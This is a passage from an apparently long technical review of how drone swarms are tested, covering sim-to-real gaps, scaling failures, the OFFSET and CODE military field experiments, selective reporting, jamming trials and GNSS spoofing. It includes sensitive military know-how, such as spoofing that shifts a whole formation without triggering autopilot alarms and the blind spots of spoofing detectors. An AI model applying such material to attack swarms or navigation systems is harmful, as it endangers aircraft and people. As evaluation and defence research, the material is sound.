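The real group was less compact than the simulated one. On average, the drone farthest from the center was 2.3 to 2.9 meters away in flight, compared with 1.4 to 1.6 meters in simulation. The drones' headings also agreed less closely in flight. The real and simulated courses were different, so the sim-to-real gap may not account for all of the discrepancy.

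Five flights are also too few to show that the swarm is reliable. In the most realistic simulated forest, it succeeded in 72 of 100 trials. A swarm with that success rate would complete five flights in a row about one time in five.

Hickling, Wynne and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Voxel-Map-Based Cooperative Indoor UAV Guidance*, repeated their flights more often but used only two drones. The drones combined their laser scans into a shared map and used it to navigate around wooden panels in a 13-by-8-meter arena. In simulated corridors, the learned controller succeeded 90.3% of the time, compared with 55% for a conventional path planner.

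The same controller was not stable enough on the real drones. The team flew the drones with a cautious conventional controller and recorded the sensor readings and the controller's commands. They then briefly trained the learned controller to imitate those commands. Longer training tended to make it worse, so they kept the version that performed best in real flight.

That version completed all 50 trials, ten on each of five courses, without a collision or human intervention. On one course, a drone waited for the other to pass through a narrow gap, then continued to its own goal. This behavior was emergent, since nobody had programmed the drones to take turns. The result is for the learned controller combined with safety software, which checked the distance between the drones and sometimes pushed one onto a wider path. The team had also selected this version for its real-world performance,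 so new courses would be a harder test.

Early flights also exposed a fault in the mapping software. The shared map was supposed to delete old obstacles, but it kept them all and gradually filled up. Testing the learned controller alone would not have revealed this, nor would a flight that ended before the map was full. Hickling and colleagues also had to filter out false obstacles that the laser scanner detected around the drone's own body.

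### From five drones to fifty

A swarm that flies without a collision with five drones may still fail with 50, even if every drone runs the same software. Choi and colleagues tested this in simulation by training a controller with four followers and then adding more. The table gives the percentage of 100 trials in which the whole group reached its destination safely.

| Followers | No obstacles | Obstacles at least 10 m apart | Obstacles at least 5 m apart |
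|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| 4 | 100% | 99% | 97% |
| 6 | 100% | 96% | 88% |
| 8 | 98% | 84% | 56% |
| 10 | 93% | 70% | 46% |

The main cause was the group's shape. The laser scanners' field of view extended only a little below the horizontal, so the drones stayed at about the same height and the group grew wider instead of taller. With ten followers, it was about 4.6 meters wide and barely fit through a 5-meter gap. Neither a test with four followers nor a test of the larger group in an open field, where it still succeeded 93% of the time, would have revealed this problem.

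The right settings can also change with swarm size. When Verdoucq and colleagues doubled their simulated flock from 10 drones to 20, the alignment gain needed to order it roughly doubled. A setting that keeps 10 drones flying together could therefore leave 20 milling around. Under some rules, a larger group also tolerates less delay.

Radio traffic may be the hardest problem. Phillips and colleagues estimate that the onboard computer could check messages from almost 4,000 drones, but that the radio network would fail long before that. Their eight drones sent a total of 16 messages a second, and 50 would send 100. If this raised the loss rate from 40% to 70%, a drone would have to send 13 messages instead of five for a 99% chance that another drone received at least one. At two messages a second, that would take six seconds, but the boxes extend only four seconds ahead. Sending messages more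 often would add to the congestion that caused the losses.

A larger swarm also has more opportunities for a rare failure. Suppose any two drones that fly near each other have a 1 in 1,000 chance of colliding during a mission. Five drones flying close together form ten pairs, so the chance of a collision is about 1%. If each drone in a group of 50 has six close neighbors, there are 150 such pairs, and the chance is about 14%. The increase could be larger if crowding makes each pair more likely to collide.

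In *Calibrate Once, Fly Any Team*, Mednikov and Gal (2026) saw crashes rise sharply with team size when they trained controllers in a detailed simulator. They avoided this by training in a simple simulator and correcting its physics with data from one drone flying alone. They tested teams of 3 to 18 drones on four tasks, using the detailed simulator as a stand-in for reality, and the corrected simulator produced better controllers than the uncorrected one in all 24 combinations. They have not yet flown the method on real drones.

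The approach is attractive for cheap swarms because a team could repeat single-drone flights after every hardware change. But the correction uses no information about other drones, so it can't account for the air one drone pushes onto another.

Testers can go from five drones to 50 in steps, for example by flying 10, 20 and then 35. Before each flight, they would use the simulator to predict message loss, delay, spacing and the number of near misses, and afterward compare the predictions with the results. If the predictions were wrong at 20 drones, they would have reason to correct the simulator before risking 35. Correct predictions at every step would justify more confidence in a flight of 50, but performance can still change suddenly as drones are added. A radio channel that can carry 40 messages a second from 20 drones may fail at the 100 a second that 50 would send.

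## Military demonstrations and field exercises

Military programs have flown much larger swarms than most university researchers can. In 2021 one operator directed 174 air and ground robots in a mock town. But organizers designed most of these events to show that a swarm could do a task, rather than to measure how often it failed.

### Three kinds of test

Militaries use the word "test" for three kinds of event:

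- A demonstration shows that a swarm can do something at least once.
- An experiment changes one factor, such as the spacing between drones at launch, and measures what difference it makes.
- An operational trial shows whether ordinary users can complete realistic missions with the swarm.

A successful demonstration shows that the task is possible, but the swarm may still fail most of the time. An experiment can show which of two spacings between drones works better, but it may not show whether soldiers could manage either. An operational trial covers the whole system, including its users, but so much varies at once that it may be hard to tell why a mission went badly. An event's name does not reliably indicate which of these kinds it is, and some events combine more than one.

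### The first large flights

In 2015 a team at the Naval Postgraduate School in California flew 50 fixed-wing drones together. *Live-Fly, Large-Scale Field Experimentation for Large Numbers of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (Chung, Clement and colleagues, 2016) describes how the team built the aircraft mostly from hobby parts, aiming for a cost of $1,000 or less each. An operator could send one order to the whole group, and the aircraft then divided the tasks among themselves.

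In earlier flights, operators using conventional control software became overloaded when they controlled more than five or six aircraft. The team therefore divided the work by task rather than by aircraft, with one person monitoring the health of all 50 and another directing their behavior.

Much of the difficulty was in preparing the aircraft on the ground. The team had learned to prepare four aircraft for every three it wanted to fly, so a flight of 50 needed 67. At 20 minutes each, one crew would have taken more than 22 hours to check them all. The team cut each check to less than ten minutes and ran three stations in parallel, which brought the total to just under four hours.

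The four-to-three ratio is a useful published measure of how often cheap aircraft are unavailable. It also means the 50 drones had already been screened, so a unit that launches every drone it has with little or no checking should expect more failures in the air than this team had.

In October 2016, three US Navy F/A-18 fighters released 103 small drones, called Perdix, over China Lake, California. The Pentagon announced the flight the following January and said the swarm had shown behaviors including collective decision-making and formation flying. The flight showed that this many drones could fly together, but the swarm's failure rate can't be determined from a single flight.

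### Six field experiments

From 2017 to 2021, DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET), a program meant to let a small infantry unit direct up to 250 air and ground robots in a city. Northrop Grumman and Raytheon BBN each led a team that built a complete swarm from small commercial machines. The Raytheon team's robots cost about $750 to $3,900 each, according to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023). Smaller companies and universities contributed tactics, sensors and other parts.

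The teams tested their swarms at military training sites, most of them mock towns. Printed square barcodes stood for hazards and items of interest (DARPA, 2020). At the final event, some of these markers had radio beacons that could "disable" a robot that came too close. A disabled drone flew back and landed, and could resume its mission only after a mobile "medic" revived it.

| Event | Date | Place | Main purpose |
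|---|---|---|---|
| FX-0 | March 2018 | Fire department training site, New York | Indoor rehearsal and first check of the software |
| FX-1 | October 2018 | Camp Roberts, California | First use of the multi-robot software and control interface |
| FX-2 | June 2019 | Fort Benning, Georgia | Surround and secure a mock city hall, in runs of up to 30 minutes |
| FX-3 | December 2019 | Camp Shelby, Mississippi | Larger swarms and networks |
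| FX-4 | 2020 | Joint Base Lewis-McChord, Washington | Find and secure several simulated items in a multi-stage mission |
| FX-6 | November 2021 | Fort Campbell, Kentucky–Tennessee border | Full-size swarms, in runs of up to 3.5 hours |

The purposes listed for FX-0, FX-1 and FX-3 are those of the Northrop Grumman team. DARPA canceled FX-5 because of the pandemic.

DARPA called these events field experiments, but they were mostly demonstrations combined with development work. At FX-4, the teams received data after each run and used it to plan a better strategy for the next, according to DARPA's *Teams Demonstrate Swarm Tactics in Fourth Major OFFSET Field Experiment* (2020). This is a sensible way to improve a swarm, but nobody can tell which change helped when tactics, software and swarm size all change between runs. The schedule also left little time to repeat runs. In DARPA's *Teams Test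 Swarm Autonomy in Second Major OFFSET Field Experiment* (2019), Timothy Chung, who had led the 50-aircraft flight before managing OFFSET, said that the pace required the teams to take risks.

Published figures for the size of the final event differ because they count different things. Northrop Grumman brought 274 robots. The Raytheon team planned for at least 250 but had 183. DARPA reported more than 300 platforms in operations that combined the two swarms. For the Northrop Grumman team, *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) reports that one person controlled up to 174 robots at once, 84 aircraft and 90 ground robots. On November 16, the day that Brown and Adams analyzed in detail, the Raytheon team placed 91 robots in the launch zone and deployed 74 of them.

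Both teams also added virtual robots, which the operator saw and commanded like real ones. In the Raytheon team's system, virtual drones could not block real drones or be blocked. The team could substitute virtual drones when strong wind kept real ones on the ground, so the size of a mixed swarm does not indicate how many real aircraft flew in bad weather.

### Networks and navigation

Northrop Grumman's team started with ordinary Wi-Fi, but the concrete buildings created large dead zones. The team then bought radios that form a mesh network, in which robots pass on one another's messages. With more than a few tens of robots, so many radios tried to transmit at once that they lost large amounts of data. Trying to resend it added to the traffic, and the network became practically unusable.

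The team worked with the supplier of the messaging software but still couldn't run hundreds of robots with it. The team eventually wrote a replacement that sends one message to a whole group instead of a copy to each member, and doesn't resend routine updates. The problem probably wouldn't have appeared in a trial with ten robots.

The Raytheon team used a cellular network with a central base station. Two neighboring drones could exchange positions only if both had a clear line of sight to the station, and buildings and trees often blocked it. Taranta and colleagues point out that this increased the risk of collision.

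One person could command 174 robots in Northrop Grumman's swarm, but poor navigation limited what the swarm could do at the final event. The mission had four phases, beginning with reconnaissance and ending with the capture of key parts of the town. Position and sensor errors kept the ground robots from moving precisely enough to enter buildings, so the team took part mainly in the reconnaissance phase.

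Taranta and colleagues also found that when individual robots failed, other robots had to take over their unfinished tasks or the commander had to change the approach. They identify a single program on the ground as a possible source of common-cause failure. It turned the operator's orders into tasks for each robot, and if it stopped, nobody could command the swarm. They planned to run copies of it on the robots.

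The team attributes the operator's main difficulties to hardware errors and insufficient automation, which sometimes left robots idle, and argues that these problems do not reflect normal operations. That seems too optimistic for a cheap swarm. The team reports sensor malfunctions, motor damage and inconsistent behavior among supposedly identical robots, and users of cheap hardware should expect the same.

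### A traffic jam over the launch zone

The best-documented emergent behavior in OFFSET was congestion. The Raytheon team's drones planned their own routes, and a drone that could not find a clear path hovered while it searched for another. When dozens took off together from a small area, they blocked one another, and hovering drained batteries that lasted only 10 to 20 minutes. Satellite positioning errors of up to 5 meters worsened the congestion because they forced the drones to keep wide gaps between them.

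Before the final event, Brown and Adams studied these jams in a controlled experiment in simulation. They varied the spacing between drones on the ground, the number of launch waves, and whether the drones stood in a square or hexagonal pattern. They ran each of the 40 combinations 20 times, for a total of 800 simulated missions.

Drones standing 2 meters apart had the fewest blockages but spent more time blocked than drones standing 4 or 5 meters apart. A drone that is stuck over the launch zone never gets far enough to be blocked anywhere else, so the number of blockages can fall as the jam gets worse. Brown and Adams concluded that total blocked time was the more reliable measure.

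Three waves led to less blocked time than one or six. The hexagonal pattern took up less ground but increased congestion. Earlier simulations at another site had shown that the best number of waves also depended on which buildings the drones had to inspect, so the results don't support using three waves as a general rule.

After the event, Brown and Adams simulated the November 16 mission plan 20 times and compared the results with the first hour of the real mission. The real swarm had 31 new blockages at the start and 195 blockages shorter than 30 seconds, compared with simulated averages of 38 and 203. The correlation between the real and simulated distributions of blockage times was 0.996, and Brown and Adams concluded that the simulator could support decisions about congestion.

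That correlation overstates the match, because short blockages were so common in both the real swarm and the simulator that they largely determine the result. The real swarm had 46 blockages lasting 30 seconds to a minute, while the simulator produced an average of 17, with a standard deviation of about 3. The simulator underestimated the longer delays, which use the most battery power. The commander's manual orders and the simulated hazards in the town, both of which the simulator left out, may explain part of the difference.

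The comparison also rests on a single real mission. The early sessions were small, and strong wind disrupted another. The joint sessions added nothing to this analysis of congestion because their logs mixed data from the two teams' robots that were difficult to separate. Nobody had told the Raytheon team in advance that the swarms would share data, which led to the mixed logs.

### The people behind one operator

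In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) measured the workload of the Raytheon team's two swarm commanders at the final event. An algorithm estimated workload by combining readings from sensors the commanders wore with a model of visual workload, and it classified 3.2% of 12,181 estimates as overload. Adams and colleagues concluded that one person can supervise 100 robots on real missions.

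If the estimates were evenly spaced, 3.2% of a three-hour mission would be just under six minutes. In an Oregon State University interview, *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams said that overload typically lasted three to five minutes and came in very stressful situations, such as a day when gusts reached 29 miles per hour. The operator may therefore be overloaded when the drones are most likely to need help.

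Both commanders were trained members of the team, and two people are too few to represent ordinary soldiers. The Northrop Grumman operator also had help from a separate commander who decided what the swarm should do, an engineer who monitored its health, and a fourth person who ran field operations. Another eight or nine people handled logistics, deployment and safety. Counting everyone, there were roughly 14 robots per person.

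An operational trial would have required soldiers, rather than engineers, to command the swarm. In *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program* (Steinquest, 2021), a DARPA contractor says the planned next step was to train a soldier to command it and then ask for the soldier's assessment. DARPA had scheduled that step for an Army event at Fort Benning in February 2022.

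### Lessons from Norwegian war games

The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment studied the operator's job mainly in simulation, partly because peacetime restrictions on drone flights are often tighter in military areas than over unpopulated civilian land. Halsør, Bentsen and colleagues (2024), in *Using drone swarms with manoeuvre units*, gave an operator up to 40 simulated drones, controlled through the same interface the institute uses for real ones. Usually one person ran the swarm, another controlled ground vehicles, a third acted as commander and a fourth played the opposing force.

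The operator could not watch 40 video feeds, so software flagged possible targets for the operator to confirm or reject. Halsør and colleagues estimate that without this software, one person could handle only about five drones. But checking false alarms took time. In one case, the operator concentrated so hard on checking possible targets in one area that important events elsewhere went unnoticed.

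Recharging caused another problem. The swarm covered its area well at first, but became disorganized once drones began returning to recharge and others replaced them. The opposing force could most easily approach unseen during these changeovers. A test that ends before the first batteries run low would miss this weakness, just as a short test could miss the coverage gap the Army found in its simulated earthquake search.

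In one game, each side used a swarm to try to find the other's command vehicle. The swarms nearly flew through each other without detecting each other. Each side found its target and was satisfied with its progress, but neither knew that its own vehicle had also been found. An operational trial that relied on users' opinions could have counted this as two successes, so testers also need an independent record of what happened.

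These games had too few players to be an operational trial, and the team kept improving the interface and the simulator during them, so they were not a controlled experiment either. Halsør and colleagues suggest playing several scenarios both with a traditional reconnaissance unit and with one that has a swarm. This comparison would come much closer to an experiment on what the swarm adds.

### The 2026 events

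On January 8, 2026, US troops launched four small drones, some carrying explosives, at inflatable tanks at Camp Blanding, Florida. A single operator commanded them, and one drone guided the other three. Officials called it the first swarm attack with live explosives on American soil, according to DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026). When asked, an official did not specify whether or how the drones had used AI.

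The demonstration showed that three types of drone could work through one communication system and strike at nearly the same time. One successful attack can't show how the other three drones would behave if they lost their leader, which is an obvious risk in a group organized this way.

The event was part of Swarm Forge, a Pentagon initiative to field swarms quickly. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* describes the initiative's request to industry, which requires each swarm to have at least four drones operating at the same time. The Pentagon also wants systems from different vendors to work together, and its desired features include "adaptive and emergent behaviors based on environmental feedback". Swarm Forge aims to use quarterly events called Crucibles, along with other work, to deliver "validated swarm packages" that are ready for transition to operational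 units in 90 days or less.

A test with four drones can show whether different vendors' products can exchange information, but it is too small to reveal a network failure like the one Northrop Grumman's team had with a few tens of robots. If units will use larger swarms, a package validated with four drones needs further tests at the intended size.

Under the directive on autonomous weapons, testers must look for unanticipated behaviors, but the request for emergent behavior makes these harder to separate from the group behaviors that developers want. The request also includes "in-field learning", which would adjust the confidence level required for the software to identify an object. A swarm that changes its own settings during a mission may no longer behave as it did in the test.

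With one Crucible each quarter and a 90-day target, a package would probably go through only one Crucible before delivery. If it failed there, the developers would have to fix the problem and retest it elsewhere, or miss the target.

The Pentagon scheduled a Crucible event for June 22 to 26, 2026, at Camp Blanding. It chose 25 companies from 133 submissions, some to perform demonstrations and others to observe (Jamison, 2026, *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*). DefenseScoop had reported that officials expected to use the event to narrow the field for awards. If so, the competing companies would have a reason to attempt missions they already know they can complete.

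The closest of these events to an operational trial was a three-week exercise on Salisbury Plain in England, where British, American and Australian soldiers flew swarms. The Australian Department of Defence (2026) reports that operators launched up to six drones at a time, compared with two in earlier exercises. The soldiers programmed the drones themselves, used them to search woodland for targets in almost continuous rain, and finished with a series of assessed missions.

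As in a development test, engineers worked alongside the soldiers, and the teams kept refining the recognition software during the missions. According to the British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026), the first two weeks went to preparation and planning, and the three nations took turns flying in the third. The main achievement it describes is that their systems could share information almost immediately. The organizers plan to add virtual drones next year to match the size of a swarm soldiers might use in combat. As with any live-virtual test, radio traffic and physical interactions at that size would still need testing with real drones.

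In November 2026 the US Army held a "live-fire demonstration" in Germany that combined coordinated drone strikes with ground robots and existing missile systems (Singsit, 2026, *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany*). Singsit says the Army is evaluating options for future formations.

### What organizers choose to report

OFFSET has the most detailed published record of these events. Its teams reported the number of blocked drones, estimates of operator workload, and network and navigation failures, but Taranta and colleagues describe collisions with the surroundings only as "occasional". Halsør and colleagues describe problems without counting them. The public accounts of Camp Blanding and Salisbury Plain report success or progress but give no failure counts, and the Australian account gives no scores for its assessed missions.

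When organizers and vendors choose which results to publish, an unreliable swarm can look reliable even if every statement about it is true. Suppose a swarm completes its mission half the time, and a team tries five times. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1 - 0.5)^5 \approx 0.97$$

A swarm that succeeds 95% of the time would almost certainly have at least one success too, so if the team publishes only a video of its best attempt, viewers can hardly tell the two swarms apart. If the team had instead announced a single attempt in advance and promised to publish the result, the better swarm would have been nearly twice as likely to succeed as the other.

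Selection also occurs before any drone flies, when vendors choose which events to enter and organizers choose the site, the mission and the wind limit. Edwards Air Force Base (2026) describes a recurring drone event, which includes swarming tactics, as a chance to "stress and showcase capabilities". These aims conflict because a good stress test continues until something fails, which a showcase is meant to avoid.

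Sometimes the selection has a sound technical reason. Brown and Adams chose November 16 partly because the network had no outages that day, which gave them consistent logs. That suited a study of congestion, but their comparison only shows how the swarm moved when the network was working. Militaries also have good reason not to tell opponents how their swarms fail. Evaluators may have counted failures privately, but without a public count, outsiders can't use the event to estimate reliability.

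Some military results are public, however. DroneXL (2026) reports scores for the weaker entries as well as the winner in a Pentagon contest for individual drones. The winner received 99.3 points, the runner-up 87.5 and the third-placed company 80.3. A comparable record of a swarm event would list every planned run, including any that organizers postponed or stopped, and include how many drones launched, how many finished and whether the group stayed coordinated.

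## Trials under jamming and loss of satellite navigation

In most published swarm flights, radios and satellite navigation worked normally. In war, an opponent would try to disrupt both. Jamming drowns out a radio or navigation signal, while spoofing sends a fake one with false data.

### How interference becomes a coordination failure

Interference can delay or stop messages, and drones that steer by old information can oscillate or collide. Radios also lose messages without jamming. The eight quadrotors that Phillips and colleagues flew missed about 40% of theirs. A jamming trial therefore needs matching flights without jamming, so that testers can tell how many of the lost messages were due to the jammer.

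Interference rarely affects every drone equally. Those closest to the jammer may miss a change of plan that the others receive, and the two groups then act on different information about the swarm. Silveria, Marques de Araujo and colleagues (2026) report a mild form of this problem, without a jammer, in *Decentralized UAV Swarms for Ground Target Protection in GPS- and Communication-Denied Environments*. Three small quadcopters circled a moving ground robot in a laboratory without sending one another messages. They should have stayed 120 degrees apart, but the angle between neighbors varied from 60 to 180 degrees. Each drone set its pace from its own estimate of the robot's speed, while its software assumed that all three were circling at the same rate. Delays in the estimates also hurt coordination.

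The drones stayed at least 0.5 meters from their neighbors while circling the robot. But they were too small to carry the necessary sensors, so a motion-capture system supplied their relative positions, with small random errors added. Real sensors can also fail to detect a neighbor, which the experiment did not simulate.

Without satellite navigation, a drone can estimate its position by adding up its own measured movements, but the error grows with time. If two drones 10 meters apart each drift 5 meters toward the other, they collide while their position reports still show the correct spacing. If the whole swarm drifts the same way, every drone is in the wrong place but the spacing stays right, so a test that measures only separation would miss the error.

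Fallback behaviors, such as returning home when contact is lost, can also cause collisions. Suppose two drones fly at 10 meters per second, one 100 meters behind the other. They enter an area where jamming blocks the operator's signal, and each turns back after ten seconds without contact. The first drone turns back just as the second enters the area, and five seconds later they meet head-on. Holding position avoids this, but a hovering drone drifts without satellite navigation or some other position reference.

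### DARPA's trials at Yuma

DARPA's Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) program tested whether a group of aircraft could keep working after losing communications or satellite navigation. During three weeks of ground and flight tests at Yuma Proving Ground, Arizona, in 2018, up to six real aircraft operated with as many as 24 simulated ones. According to DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018), the tests included scenarios without communications or GPS for extended periods.

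A human commander gave the group its objectives. The aircraft shared information, divided the tasks, and searched for and engaged targets, including some that appeared unexpectedly. When they lost contact with the commander, they kept pursuing the original plan's objectives. Under the older approach, an aircraft that lost contact reverted to its last programmed mission.

The program's final demonstration, in February 2019, used six real aircraft and up to 14 simulated ones. DARPA (2019) describes four runs in which the team switched on virtual targets, threats and countermeasures. It reports that the aircraft met their objectives but gives no scores for individual runs.

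DARPA does not explain how it denied communications and GPS. Defense One's *The US Military’s Drone Swarm Strategy Just Passed a Key Test* refers to "heavy electronic attack", but DARPA's announcement does not mention this and describes the air defenses as simulated. The method matters because switching off a receiver is a simpler test than jamming it. The software can detect the loss at once when a receiver is switched off, whereas under jamming a signal may come and go, or positions may become less accurate before they disappear.

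It is also unclear which communication links failed. Cutting the link to the commander tests whether the aircraft can finish a plan on their own, while cutting the links between aircraft tests whether they can still coordinate. DARPA's reference to "minimal communication" suggests that some messages got through.

CODE therefore shows that a small group could continue a mission with some loss of communications and navigation, but not how a large, cheap swarm would behave under jamming. In a group of 30 with six real aircraft, only 15 of the 435 pairs are made up of two real aircraft. The real aircraft in the final demonstration also had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft the software was meant for. DARPA scaled the virtual threats to match, but an aircraft flying ten times as fast travels ten times as far during the same gap in messages.

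### The Navy's Silent Swarm

The US Navy has held Silent Swarm, a two-week event in Michigan, every summer since 2022. Participants bring electronic warfare equipment that small uncrewed aircraft, boats and other vehicles can carry. *NSWC Crane leads Silent Swarm electromagnetic spectrum experimentation event* (Miller, 2023) describes the purpose as developing early-stage capabilities, so the event comes well before an operational trial.

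At the first event, participants tested more than 17 technologies. Some sessions tested whether communications would keep working, and others tried to disrupt them, according to NSWC Crane, the Navy laboratory that leads the event. Its staff ran hundreds of simulated experiments on site so that teams could plan before they used the range. As in OFFSET, participants could change their code or tactics between sessions, which makes the results hard to compare.

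The Navy's account of that event gives no performance results. TWZ's *Silent Swarm Exercise Accelerates Navy’s Path To Distributed Electronic Warfare Future* reports that the 2024 exercise involved more than 57 technologies, but notes that details remained limited. In NSWC Crane's account, the project lead called the results "stunning", and one example was a small boat working with an aircraft and an underwater vehicle. This example shows that different machines can work together, but not whether a large group would stay coordinated under jamming.

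In 2025, teams used swarms to "attack" and "defend" locations in Lake Huron while everyone collected data on which technologies gave the greatest advantage, according to Alpena CRTC's *Silent Swarm 25 brings innovation, experimentation to Alpena*. This kind of contest is closer to facing a real opponent than a fixed test is. The Alpena News' *U.S. Navy Silent Swarm 26 exercise underway in Alpena* (2026) says the latest event runs from July 13 to 24 but reports no results.

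### A flight with measured results

Researchers have published more precise results from smaller flights. *Swarming Without an Anchor (SWA)* (2025) imitated the jamming of satellite navigation by switching three hovering drones at the same moment to software that used no satellite positions. The drones could still measure their positions relative to one another. The group drifted 100 meters, at up to 7 meters per second, without splitting or colliding.

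This is good evidence that relative measurements can keep a small group together. But a swarm that drifts 100 meters in formation could still leave its permitted area or hit a building. Switching all the drones at once also made the test easier, because real jamming could affect them at different times. Switching them one by one would make the test harder.

### Anti-jamming methods in simulation and on a real vehicle

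Most research on resisting jamming uses simulation. *Coordinated Anti-Jamming Resilience in Swarm Networks via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Abolhassani, Erpek and colleagues, 2025) simulated ten pairs of radios that shared four channels with one jammer. The transmitters learned by trial and error which channel and power level to use. After training, each relied only on what it could sense locally. The learned method delivered over 50% more data than two simpler methods.

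That figure describes only the radio network, because the simulation did not model flight. The method maximizes the total throughput of all ten pairs, which could rise by half even if one pair got almost nothing through. In a swarm, a drone that receives almost nothing might cause a collision. The jammer reacted to transmissions with fixed probabilities and did not adapt to the swarm's responses.

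*Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Collaborative UAV Relay Networks under Jamming Attacks* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2025) adds movement to the jamming problem. Its drones relay messages and have to avoid both collisions and jamming.

Barajas, Jeardoe and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient Control Loops in Autonomous Vehicles Under Adversarial Jamming*, instead measured how jamming affected the path of a real vehicle, a small ground robot. It drove around a 1-meter square while a jammer disrupted its Wi-Fi for five seconds. The team compared two ways of escaping to another frequency band:

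| Method | Average time to reconnect | Typical path error |
|---|---|---|
| One radio leaves its band and joins another | 2.5 s | 2.84 cm |
| A second radio is already connected on the other band | 0.14 s | 0.60 cm |

The second radio clearly helped, although the paper overstates how consistently it did so. It reports that the worst lap with two radios was better than the best lap with one, but its own figures are 0.88 and 0.70 centimeters, respectively.

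The errors were small partly because the robot was slow. It took a minute to drive 4 meters, so it covered about 17 centimeters in 2.5 seconds. A drone flying at 5 meters per second would cover more than 12 meters in the same time. The reconnection times also exclude the time taken to detect the jamming. The jammer sent a steady signal and did not follow the robot to the other band. Barajas and colleagues acknowledge that a jammer that did follow could defeat the method.

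The experiment used one robot, so it can't show whether a group would split or collide. But it measured the effect of jamming on movement, which the simulation by Abolhassani and colleagues did not. A comparable swarm trial would record separation, splitting and position error at several measured levels of packet loss.

### The source of a 40% improvement

The review *A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms* (Joshi, Chu and colleagues, 2026) cites a "40% higher success rate against communication attacks" for swarms with learned policies than for swarms with traditional protocols.

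The review credits this result to Lv, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based UAV Swarm Communications Against Jamming*. They developed a method for choosing which drones relay messages and how much power to transmit with, when the drones know little about the network or the jammer in advance. Their abstract reports gains in simulation and experiments, measured by bit error rate (the share of data bits received incorrectly), energy use and overall utility. It doesn't mention a success rate or the 40% figure.

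The review gives no conditions for the figure except that the jamming was simulated. It leaves out the number of drones, the kind of jammer and the definition of success. The size of the gain is also ambiguous, since a 40% increase from a success rate of 50% could mean 70% or 90%. The figure therefore can't be used to predict how often a jammed swarm would complete its mission.

### Why live jamming tests are difficult

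Most countries prohibit jamming without government permission because it can also block other people's radios. Satellite navigation signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, so interference can affect airliners, ships and phones well outside the test area. Before an outdoor trial, testers usually have to agree on times, locations and power limits with the authorities, who then warn pilots. Testers may get only a few short sessions, at lower power than an opponent would use.

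Few sites are large and remote enough for these trials. The Michigan range that hosts Silent Swarm has 17,000 square miles of military airspace, according to DVIDS's *From concept to capability*. AFCEA's *Navy's Silent Swarm Event Goes High and Loud* reports that the event drew applications for 170 technologies in a single year. Albon's *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (2025) reports that most commercial firms have no access to test space with the conditions their products might face in the field. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit wants to change this.

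Secrecy also makes these trials harder. Militaries don't want to reveal what they know about an opponent's jammers, so companies without access to that information have to test against substitutes. Anyone within radio range of an outdoor test may also be able to record how the swarm responds. Results are therefore less likely to be made public when a trial is more realistic.

Shielded chambers and cabled hardware rigs avoid much of the legal and secrecy problem. They can test how radios and software respond to realistic signals, but most are too small for a 50-drone formation.

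### An opponent who adapts

Unlike the wind, an opponent can change tactics after seeing the swarm. Past trials are therefore not a random sample of future missions, and even unlimited access to test ranges would not change that.

Suppose a swarm completes every mission under nine kinds of interference and fails every mission under a tenth. If testers choose among the ten at random, the swarm will succeed about 90% of the time. An opponent who discovers the tenth can use it every time and reduce the success rate to zero. More random trials would make the 90% estimate more precise, but it still wouldn't predict how the swarm would perform against that opponent.

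Expendable swarms may make such weaknesses easier to find, because lost drones leave hardware and software for an opponent to study.

Drone designers also adapt to jamming. TWZ's *Fiber Optic FPV Drones Featured In Navy Electronic Warfare Exercise* describes drones at Silent Swarm 25 that are linked to their operators by fiber-optic cable instead of radio. Managing 50 cables in a moving swarm would be difficult, though. Testers can use fuzz testing to imitate an opponent who adapts, but only with the kinds of interference that their simulator includes.

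### Cutting every link

Testers can avoid predicting an opponent's exact methods by assuming that jamming works completely. They cut all communication and satellite navigation and check what the swarm does. For an expendable swarm, an acceptable result might be that every drone lands inside a set area, even if none completes the mission. This could limit the damage without requiring testers to estimate how likely jamming is.

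The limit holds only if losing everything is the worst case, which may not be true for a swarm. Drones that all lose contact at once can turn back together, but the two drones in the earlier example collided because one turned back before the other. Testers therefore also need to cut links at different times, cut them for only part of the group, and restore them while some drones are already returning.

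Testers can't try every combination of drones losing contact. If each of 50 drones either has contact or doesn't, there are 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, possibilities at any moment. A better approach is a fallback that is safe whatever a drone's neighbors do. For example, each drone could return at its own altitude, measured by a barometer, which needs no radio signal. But with 5 meters between levels, 50 drones would need a stack 245 meters high, and they would still have to descend without colliding.

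### False data that looks valid

Cutting every link does not test how a drone responds to spoofing, because false data that looks valid will not trigger the drone's fallback, however well that fallback works.

*Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) reports a software-in-the-loop test of eight simulated drones running the ArduPilot autopilot. False navigation data moved all eight about 10 meters off course, but none of the autopilot's built-in alarms went off in any of the 20 runs. A monitor separate from the autopilot would have detected the problem. Checking the distances between the drones would not have revealed the error, because they all moved together.

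Whether a defense works can depend on the formation and the kind of false signal, so testing against only one kind can be misleading. *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026) evaluated a detector for a swarm of 16 drones. The detector caught false signals from a single nearby transmitter every time. It also caught every case of another kind, which left the distances between drones unchanged, when the drones' heights varied by about a meter above and below the average. With a variation of 0.3 meters, the detection rate for this second kind fell as low as 2%, and with all the drones at the same height it was zero. The detector also found nothing when the false data shifted every drone by exactly the same amount.

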